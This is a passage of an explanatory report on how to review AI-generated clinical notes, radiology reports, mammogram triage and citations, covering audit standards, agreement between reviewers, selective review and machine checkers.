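The review standard can matter even more than the question. In *One note in three*, an audit completed in August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes. The consultations were 57 mock British appointments with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 simulated American ones, and 40 that the researchers wrote. One product produced two versions of each note, so the audit covered 565 notes.

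AI models did nearly all of the reviewing, in three steps:

1. One model went through every note twelve times, eleven times looking for a known kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
2. Two models from different companies read the full note and transcript for each remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so.
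3. A third model decided the cases on which they split.

The panel upheld 618 candidate errors. Roughly 265 of these were distinct, since several passes could find the same mistake. At least one upheld error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

Some of the errors were serious. Two products recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations. One note listed half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another listed an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer was inaudible, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. A patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

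This audit did not give the software access to patient records, so invented names and dates might be rarer in a hospital that does. Excluding these two kinds of error, 24.8% of notes had a failure. The rate varied from 13.5% to 43.4% between the sources of the consultations, so the overall figure partly reflects how many consultations came from each source.

### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on their own standard. They gave one of the reviewing models a more lenient instruction for 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors. The original instruction was to reject a candidate wherever the model could defend doing so. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

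| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 upheld 902 candidates it had previously rejected and rejected none it had upheld. The instruction lowered the threshold for calling something an error. The effect was clearest for text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel upheld 4.3% of candidates and the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is worth moving, but a reviewer looking for a reason to dismiss the complaint will easily find one.

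Under the strict standard, the panel was also more likely to uphold errors that a reviewer can settle by looking at the text. Across the whole audit, it upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of those involving invented content, but only 6.1% of those involving omissions. To uphold an omission, a reviewer must decide that the missing fact belonged in the note.

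The two strict models agreed on 86.2% of the 5,898 candidates, close to the raw agreement in the worked example. Their kappa was only 0.44 because both rejected most candidates and would have agreed on about three quarters by chance.

### What this implies for human audits

No clinician received the two instructions, so the change from 9.3% to 79.0% doesn't measure how far people's verdicts would move. A clinician might partly ignore an instruction to dismiss anything arguable.

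Clinicians checked samples of the results. Fox, a physician, reviewed 21 errors that the panel had upheld and nine that it had rejected despite rating them important, without knowing which were which. Fox judged 20 of the upheld errors and all nine of the rejected ones genuine. An independent clinician reviewed 12 other upheld errors and four rejected ones, and judged all 16 genuine.

On these items, both clinicians applied a standard closer to the lenient one. But together they accepted 45 of the 46 items, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to accept an error when asked to check it. The two clinicians saw different items, so the study can't show whether they agree with each other. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially, though they did not use their own products in the audit.

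Other evidence suggests that clinicians' standards differ widely. Fox and colleagues cite a study that asked ten clinicians whether documentation errors flagged by software were real. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that researchers interpret on the same scale as kappa.

This makes it hard to compare audits by different teams. In three earlier audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in Fox's. Some of the difference comes from the products. In Biro's test, the same reviewers found that omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of another's. But none of the three audits reports how much its standard contributed. Taylor's pilot, the only audit that counted notes as Fox and colleagues did, found omissions in 18% of them, close to Fox's 15.4%.

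Even the definition of an omission varies. Of 40 rejected omissions examined in a second check, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. An auditor who expects allergies in the allergy section would count one recorded elsewhere as missing. A hospital that buys a scribe with a "5% error rate" therefore needs to know what the vendor's reviewers counted as an error.

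### Eleven scribes against 18 clinicians

Fox's audit had no notes written by people, so it can't show whether the scribes did worse than clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study that made this comparison. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration gave audio recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

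The human notes scored higher in all five cases. According to The Hospitalist, the gap was especially large in a case of acute back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. Some recordings were difficult. NEJM Clinician reports that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and both people wore masks in one.

The raters used a modified version of the PDQI-9, a common scale for the quality of clinical notes. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* explains that the original has nine items, each scored from 1 to 5, for a total between 9 and 45. They cover whether a note is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent. For AI notes, *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* used a ten-item version that drops "up to date"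 and adds freedom from hallucination and from bias.

Raters may score broad qualities such as accuracy differently. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* defines a fully accurate note as one that is true and contains no incorrect information. The definition doesn't specify how many points a rater should deduct for one wrong dose in an otherwise perfect note. One rater might give a 4 because the rest of the note is right, and another a 1 because the dose is dangerous.

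That paper describes the original scale as highly reliable, but a 2017 study by Walker and others found it unreliable in emergency medicine. Fox and colleagues report that the correlation between two ratings of each of 220 notes was just 0.07. Scores depended more on the rater than on the note, and one rating accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in the other.

Reddy's study reduced this problem by having six raters score each note. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

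*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Averaging the scores of six raters would raise reliability from Walker's single-rater figure of 0.07 to only 0.31, whereas a single-rater reliability of 0.5 would rise to 0.86. Averaging therefore helps much more when raters already agree moderately well than when they barely agree.

Poor agreement alone wouldn't explain a gap of 23.5 points, though. Random disagreement between raters makes a gap between two groups of notes harder to detect, but it doesn't consistently favour one group when the raters don't know which is which. The study is good evidence that the human notes were better on average in these five cases, but it would be much weaker evidence for ranking two scribes with similar scores. It compared unedited AI drafts with finished human notes, so it doesn't show how good the drafts would have been after a clinician reviewed them.

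### Getting reviewers to agree

Splitting a broad question into narrow ones should help reviewers agree. To answer "Is the note accurate?", a reviewer has to find the errors, weigh them and choose a number, whereas two reviewers can both look up the answer to "Does the recording support this dose?" The researchers who assessed outpatient notes dropped the "useful" item because its wording was too ambiguous to apply. Narrow questions may miss problems that nobody thought of in advance, so reviewers still need a way to report them.

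Reviewers also need a written standard for borderline cases. Dai and colleagues told annotators to use only what was visible in the photograph and not to guess what had happened before or would happen next. *Project NARRATE* recommends detailed anchors, which describe what a report must contain to earn each score. For clinical notes, the standard should define whether a fact under the wrong heading counts as missing and whether a reasonable inference counts as an error. The choice about inferences can greatly change the result. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which the share of notes flagged for hallucinations fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable inferences counted as supported.

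A written standard makes reviewers' verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Two reviewers following Fox's strict instruction could agree on every verdict and still dismiss mistakes that a clinician would want fixed. The standard should suit the purpose of the review. A clinician about to sign a note should correct anything worth correcting, while a hospital comparing vendors may prefer to count only errors that are hard to dispute.

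An organisation can test whether a standard works by having two people independently review the same sample. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdicts, since people tend to follow suggestions from colleagues as well as machines. The sample also needs to be large enough to measure agreement precisely. Dai and colleagues' 120 examples gave a confidence interval for kappa of 0.60 to 0.84, even on their favourable assumption about chance. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), which evaluates AI clinical notes, measured agreement on only ten.

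Disagreements can go to adjudication, in which another person makes the final decision. Dai and colleagues had a third reviewer settle every disagreement. Singla and colleagues instead used a system that grouped annotators' answers by meaning and chose the largest group. It broke ties in favor of corrections that annotators had made with high confidence.

Adjudication works best when the adjudicator doesn't know where each verdict came from. The adjudicators in *Objectify, Don't Delete* did know, so the paper treats its corrected figure for the share of flagged errors that were genuine as an upper limit.

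Using two reviewers and an adjudicator also takes more work than it may seem to. In the worked example, reviewing 100 answers takes 200 first verdicts and 14 rulings. Errors that both reviewers approve never reach the adjudicator, just as errors can get past machine checkers that share a mistake. When each reviewer calls 90% of the answers correct, both approve 83 of them, and the adjudicator sees none of those.

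Adjudication produces a single verdict for each item even when the reviewers disagreed. Researchers should report how closely the reviewers agreed before adjudication, because this shows how much the final verdicts might change with a different adjudicator.

### When disagreement is useful

Reviewers sometimes disagree because the rules don't say what counts as an error. Verdone and colleagues' hospital had 18 senior breast radiologists with different reporting styles. Some gave the size and position of every cyst, while others wrote only that there were benign cysts in both breasts. Where such differences don't change the diagnosis or the recommendation, reviewers have to decide for themselves whether a missing detail is an error. The department could address this by deciding which details it wants in a report, but more training in reading images won't resolve it.

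Other disagreements come from ambiguity in the source material. In Lyu and colleagues' study, annotators agreed fairly well about whether a picture showed people as equals or in a hierarchy (kappa 0.68) and less well about whether it showed personal independence or duty to a group (0.54). The automatic methods also did worse on the second question, which Lyu and colleagues take as a sign that the visual evidence is ambiguous. For example, a family gathered around a table could be celebrating one person's choice or expecting that person to conform.

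Forcing a single verdict on an ambiguous item loses information. A radiology report can describe a shadow as possibly a nodule and recommend another scan. A benchmark can accept either of two answers or drop the question. If a dataset keeps only the majority verdict, a 2–1 split looks the same as a unanimous decision, so it's worth storing the individual verdicts as well.

The pattern of disagreement helps to identify its cause. If reviewers repeatedly split on the same kind of statement, the standard probably doesn't cover it. If one reviewer differs from everyone else on many kinds of statement, that reviewer may need training or may be noticing something the others miss. The only way to tell which is to check the source.

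### Inconsistent verdicts as training data

Developers also use human verdicts to train vision-language models, which answer questions about images, so an inconsistent verdict can affect how a model behaves on images no reviewer has seen.

Singla and colleagues trained a small model by having it generate eight answers to each question. An answer earned 0.7 points for matching the answer key and 0.3 for following the required format. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and those below it less likely.

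Suppose a photograph shows three whole elephants and the trunk of a fourth. One reviewer enters "three" in the answer key, and another enters "four" for a similar photograph. Training then rewards the model for ignoring the trunk in one case and counting it in the other, and the model can't determine from the photographs which rule to follow.

If a question has two possible answers and a share *e* of the key is wrong at random, the right answer's average advantage over the wrong one shrinks from 0.7 points to

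0.7(1 − 2*e*)

With 10% of the key wrong, the advantage is 0.56, so training still favors right answers, but the signal is weaker. For questions with many possible answers, a wrong key may match none of the eight attempts. All eight then miss the 0.7 points, and the model can learn only the format from that question.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because a model can learn the pattern. If one reviewer handles all the charts and accepts rounded figures, while another handles the photographs and insists on exact counts, the model may learn to round figures from charts. If all the reviewers tend to approve whatever answer the drafting model proposed, the new model learns the drafting model's mistakes. Agreement between reviewers would then be high, so alpha would not reveal the problem.

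The trained model's accuracy rose on all four types of question, including from 21.5% to 39.3% on the hardest. But Singla and colleagues didn't compare training on consistent keys with training on inconsistent ones, so their results don't show how much harm inconsistent verdicts do. An ordinary test might not reveal the harm, because if the test key contained the same systematic mistake, the model's repetitions of it would be marked correct, as happened with Ahuja's faulty answer key.

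## Can selective review and machine checking replace part of the work?

An organisation without enough reviewers to check everything carefully can send them only some of the outputs, or have software check the outputs first. Breast-screening programmes have tested selective review on tens of thousands of women. The evidence on machine checkers comes mostly from benchmarks.

### Thresholds, tiers and random audits

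With a confidence threshold, the system gives each output a confidence score, and people check only those below a cut-off. For example, an accounts department might check every invoice field that scores below 95%. With risk tiers, the amount of checking depends on how likely an error is or how much harm it could do. The department might pay small bills from regular suppliers automatically, have one person check larger ones, and require two people to approve a payment to a new bank account. In a random audit, people compare randomly chosen outputs with their sources, whatever the outputs' score or tier.

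A stricter threshold catches more errors but gives people more work. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, measured this trade-off on 114,229 mammograms, 864 of them from women with cancer. An AI model called Mirai scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer within a year, and the researchers simulated leaving the lowest-scoring mammograms unread. Radiologists had read every mammogram, so the data also show which cancers they had found in the mammograms that the simulation left unread.

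| Highest score left unread | Share of mammograms unread | Cancers among them | Cancers radiologists had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 |
| 0.30 | 84% | 315 | 205 |

The last column shows the cancers that would be lost by not reading, which are only those radiologists had found. These losses grow faster than the number of mammograms left unread. At a threshold of 0.05, the programme loses one cancer for every 1,371 unread mammograms. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 loses one more for every 397 additional unread mammograms. However, the 0.20 threshold would spare 5,803 healthy women a recall.

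Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a threshold of 0.05 would cause no overall increase in missed cancers if radiologists, with fewer mammograms to read, found 30% of the cancers they now miss in the mammograms they still read. The researchers describe the 30% figure as hypothetical, but finding 23% would be enough at this threshold. At a threshold of 0.20, the programme would miss 75 more cancers than before even if radiologists found all 66 cancers they had missed in the mammograms they would still read.

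### Cancer stays rare after triage

Triage makes cancer more common among the remaining mammograms, which should help radiologists find it, but the increase is small. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who worked with Evans on the study of rare cancers. Wolfe points out that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer, removing half of the mammograms raises the rate among the rest to only 0.8%.

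In the best case, all the removed mammograms are normal. If a programme removes a share *r* of mammograms, the cancer rate among the rest then rises from *p* to *p*/(1 − *r*). Removing 90% would raise a rate of 0.4% to 4%, still far below the 50% in many reading experiments. In Bernstein's data, the rate rises from 0.76% to 1.1% at the 0.05 threshold and to 2.2% at 0.20.

Radiologists might still read better because they have fewer images to read or know that the software flagged these as suspicious. Bernstein and colleagues warn that this knowledge could also lead to more unnecessary recalls.

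### Confident errors

Thresholds fail when a system is confident but wrong, as may happen when it mistakes an invoice's clearly printed subtotal for the total due. To catch that error, the accounts department would have to set its threshold so high that people checked nearly every invoice. Similarly, in Bernstein's simulation, radiologists would have to read 90% of the mammograms to leave only three cancers among those they didn't read.

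Better software doesn't necessarily solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial product that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. But the share of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round, that received the top score was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one.

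Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, so no software could have flagged them. Even so, a hospital that tested the update only on cancers its own radiologists had found would see the improvement but not learn that the software was no better at detecting the cancers the radiologists had missed.

A random audit is as likely to select confident errors as other errors, but it needs a large sample when errors are rare. At Bernstein's 0.05 threshold, about 0.12% of the unread mammograms show cancer. A random sample of 400 would contain no cancers 62% of the time. An audit would need about 8,400 mammograms to include ten cancers. The auditors wouldn't find all ten, since radiologists had missed 19 of the 49 cancers in the unread group.

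Screening programmes can also count the cancers that doctors diagnose later, while clinics depend more on audits to find errors in signed notes. But serious errors in notes are more common than cancers among cleared mammograms, so clinics can audit a much smaller sample. They can also sample more heavily where errors are more dangerous, such as in notes that change a prescription, and adjust for this when calculating the overall error rate.

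### One radiologist instead of two

The strongest evidence for selective review comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, but a second read only those the software scored 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. The software also marked suspicious areas.

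Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%, which means roughly 88% of mammograms had one reader instead of two. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0), according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results. Over two years, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (93 cancers). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The difference could therefore be due to chance, although Lund University announced fewer missed cancers in its headline. The trial did show that the rate with AI was unlikely to be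 more than 20% higher than the rate without it, which was the limit the researchers had set in advance.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise came from the additional cancers. Many of these would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them earlier may help the women, but the figures don't show how many would have caused harm if left alone.

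Because the software both assigned the readers and marked the images, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Its result supports replacing some second readings when the remaining reader has AI help, but it doesn't show that mammograms with low scores need no reader.

### No radiologist for low-risk mammograms

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial of that more radical step. The trial applied two strategies to the mammograms of 31,301 women. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination. Under the AI strategy, the software declared low-risk examinations normal and two radiologists read the others with AI support.

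According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software cleared 19,917 examinations without human review and sent 11,384 to radiologists. Readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under the standard one. But it recalled 14.8% more women, and the trial couldn't show that this increase stayed within its preset limit.

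The extra cancers are good evidence that automated clearance can be used in a screening programme without lowering the number of cancers found. Some cancers could still have been missed in the cleared group, if AI support on the other examinations helped find more than enough to make up for them. Even after this large reduction, radiologists found cancer in only about 2% of the examinations they read, as expected from Wolfe's calculation.

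A retrospective study in the United States found a less favourable trade-off. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) describes how Hannah Milch and her colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles ran a commercial AI system on past screening examinations. The system sorted them into low, intermediate and elevated risk. For the 26,693 standard digital mammograms, the results were:

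| | Cancers flagged | Women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% |
| AI, elevated risk only | 74.4% | 14.0% |
| AI, intermediate or elevated risk | 94.0% | 41.8% |

If radiologists read only the intermediate and elevated groups, they would skip 58% of the mammograms, which contain 6% of the cancers. If they read only the elevated group, they would skip 86% of the mammograms, which contain 26% of the cancers. Radiologists would have missed some of these cancers anyway.

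Milch's team emphasises the system's high negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who have no cancer. It was 99.8% when the system flagged only elevated risk, compared with 99.9% for radiologists. These values are high mainly because cancer is rare. At Wolfe's cancer rate of 0.4%, a program that cleared every woman without looking at the images would have a negative predictive value of 99.6%.

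### Reviewing only the AI's reports

Hospitals could also check only the reports drafted by AI and not those written by radiologists. This makes sense if AI reports contain many more errors. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) review 101 studies of AI-drafted medical reports in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. In one chest X-ray study, experts accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The rates of missed findings were 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. Huang, Zhu and Ni judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias.

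*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* gives a more detailed comparison for a model called MAIRA-X. Nine radiologists assessed AI and original reports on 561 examinations, with three assessments of each report:

| Share of reports | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without changes | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| With an error in an existing sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
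| With an omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| With a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| With a critical error confirmed by senior radiologists | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The AI's sentences were nearly as good as the radiologists', but its reports left out more. In the original assessments, AI reports were about 1.5 times as likely as the radiologists' to contain a critical error. When the three most senior radiologists reconsidered the cases, the ratio rose to about 2.6 by majority verdict.

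By the senior radiologists' figures, 31 of every 1,000 AI reports would contain a critical error, compared with 12 of every 1,000 reports by radiologists. If reviewers caught the same share of errors in both, checking the AI reports would prevent more harm per hour. But a hospital that never checked its radiologists' reports would leave the critical errors in those 12 uncorrected and wouldn't know whether its AI was better or worse than its staff. A random audit should therefore include both kinds of report.

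The comparison doesn't justify sending out AI reports unread, because a radiologist had examined the image for each original report and nobody had for the AI's. The study also found the model weak at recognising misplaced tubes and catheters, which can need immediate correction. A hospital could use this finding to set its risk tiers, with extra checks for intensive-care patients with several tubes.

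### Checking a claim against a page

To check a statement against a document, a machine checker finds the page that should support it and decides whether it does. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, describe a system that does this for answers with page citations:

1. It splits the answer into claims and pairs each one with the page it cites.
2. AI models check the claim separately against the page's machine-read text and against an image of the page.
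3. If both support the claim, the system keeps it. In milder disagreements, the image check prevails, because text recognition often misses stamps, signatures and handwriting. If one check confirms the claim and the other finds it false, the system keeps the claim but flags it.
4. If the cited page doesn't support the claim, the system looks at up to two pages on either side. It corrects the page number if it finds support there, and otherwise removes the claim.

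The researchers tested AtomCite on 928 citations, most of which they had deliberately made wrong. With models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, it judged about 93% of them correctly. Its repairs raised the share of correct citations from 34% to between 87% and 90%, and it kept about 92% of the correct claims. Checkers that had only the text were less accurate, mainly because they rejected correct citations.

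The starting point of 34% was artificial. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 citations are wrong. At roughly the rates AtomCite achieved with Google's model, it would flag 48 of the wrong citations and 91 of the correct ones. A person could then check 139 citations instead of 1,000, and only two wrong ones would go unflagged. About a third of the flagged citations would be wrong, compared with one in 20 of the full set. Errors would therefore be much more common among the citations the reviewer checks than cancers are among the cases a radiologist reads after triage.

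Without a person checking, the 91 false alarms would matter more, because the system might delete true statements. On mistakes that AI models had made naturally, it also moved citations to the right page only 51% to 59% of the time. Qian and colleagues recommend that a person approve removals when the stakes are high.

Recordings and images are harder to check in this way. For a clinical note, the checker needs to process the audio again, since the scribe's transcript may contain the same mistake as the note. For a negative finding on an X-ray, it has to read the whole image, which amounts to a second diagnosis.

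### Omissions and inventions

AtomCite checks only what the output states, so it can't find omissions, and neither can a reviewer who only follows evidence links. To find an allergy missing from a clinical note, a machine checker has to start from the recording, list what matters and look for each item in the note.

A machine checker also needs a standard for what belongs in the note. In Fox's audit of ambient scribes, the AI panel looked specifically for omissions but upheld only 6.1% of the ones proposed. With a different standard, a machine can make the opposite mistake. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used a checklist to score descriptions of scientific charts, and people scored 120 of the same descriptions.

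| Problem | Descriptions flagged by people | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing visual features | 11 | 110 | 11 |
| Missing statement of the chart's purpose | 1 | 79 | 1 |
| Invented content | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 |

GPT-4o treated almost every gap in the checklist as a fault but missed 28 of the 30 descriptions in which people found invented content. Its scores averaged 15 points below people's on a 100-point scale. The difference ranged from 9 points for one model's descriptions to 26 for GPT-5.2's, which were the best in the study, so it would be harder to correct than a constant difference. A developer who used these scores would underestimate how much better GPT-5.2 was than the other models.

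Newer models may make better judges, but they can also make up details they can't see. Oamen and colleagues blurred chart labels that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, then asked models what the labels were. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases, while Google's similarly capable Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. An organisation should therefore test a machine checker on illegible documents as well as clear ones before relying on it.

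The researchers also gave models charts with partly false captions, much as a checker might receive an image with a partly false draft. When the models' descriptions addressed a false claim, GPT-5.2 followed the chart instead of the caption about 89% of the time, but Phi-4, a smaller model, did so only 5% of the time. This suggests that machine checkers, like human reviewers, can show something like automation bias.

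### Cases on which people also disagree

Even a good checker will sometimes disagree with people because the case is unclear. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested this on AI-generated videos in which a process continues out of view, such as a mattress deflating while the lights are off. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered yes-or-no questions about the videos, and three people independently answered the same questions for 180 of them.

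| Question | Agreement between machine and people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the process continue out of view? | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| Was it physically plausible? | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Did the scene stay consistent? | 86.0% | 91.1% |
| Was the object properly hidden? | 87.8% | 65.9% |
| Did the requested action happen? | 90.3% | 88.5% |

The machine agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, and considerably better on whether the object was hidden. People often disagreed among themselves on the cases where the machine disagreed with them. Ma and colleagues attribute many of these disagreements to questions without a clear boundary, such as how dark a room must be before the lights count as off.

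Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If three people split two to one, the machine can agree with at most two of them. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of whether the machine was right. Cases where all three people agree and the machine doesn't are more informative. In one disputed video, for example, the machine mistook a stick's fast movement for an object jumping from one place to another.

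When a machine and a reviewer disagree on an unclear case, an adjudicator may have to set a rule as well as judge the video.

### Shared blind spots

A second checker helps most when it misses different errors from the first. In Bernstein's data, at the 0.20 threshold, the AI cleared 20% of the cancers that radiologists had found but 55% of those they had missed. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the AI and the radiologists would have missed about 38 of the same cancers, but they missed 82. Some of these may not have been visible to anyone, but others may have been hard for both.

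Two AI systems could share even more mistakes if they learned from the same data. MAIRA-X learned from a hospital's past reports, and reviewers found at least one error in about 15% of the original reports in the study. If radiologists at that hospital tend to miss a certain finding, a report-writing model and a checker trained on the same archive could both learn to miss it. Qian and colleagues also cite research showing that language models favour their own text.

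A checker from another company may help, but two companies' models can still make the same mistake if both work from the same faulty text. AtomCite's results suggest giving the checker better evidence, such as the page image instead of the text the first system extracted from it. To measure how often the checker shares the first system's mistakes, an organisation can plant errors the first system actually made, rather than invented ones, and count how many the checker misses.

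### What a human adjudicator adds

People can bring in evidence that neither machine has. A bookkeeper can phone a supplier about a smudged invoice, and a doctor can ask the patient which dose they take. People can also find errors in the answer key. In Qian and colleagues' study, a simple rule had labelled 2,468 naturally occurring citations as wrong because they pointed to a page outside the expected set. Two people, who saw neither the labels nor the machines' verdicts, examined the 914 cases in which at least one checker disagreed with the rule. They agreed that 450 of those citations were correct and disagreed with each other on another 109.

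Under the original labels, the text-only checker seemed better than AtomCite. The human audit showed that the text-only checker had rejected 44% to 49% of the correct citations, compared with 5% to 12% for AtomCite. It had seemed accurate because it agreed with the rule, which had also been rejecting correct citations.

Adjudication can also use up the time that automation saves. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, find that triage consistently halves radiologists' workload, but warn that replacing the second reader with AI may move work to the people who settle disagreements. The workload also depends on how the AI is used. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, using AI as an additional reader found more cancers but increased the workload by 6%, while a simulated triage system cut it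 by 37% and still identified every cancer that routine screening had found.

Cases where the checks agree also need some human review. In the AtomCite study, the checkers and the rule agreed on 1,554 citations, and the annotators examined a random 50 of them. They found no mistakes, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.3%, or about 113 wrong labels among the 1,554.
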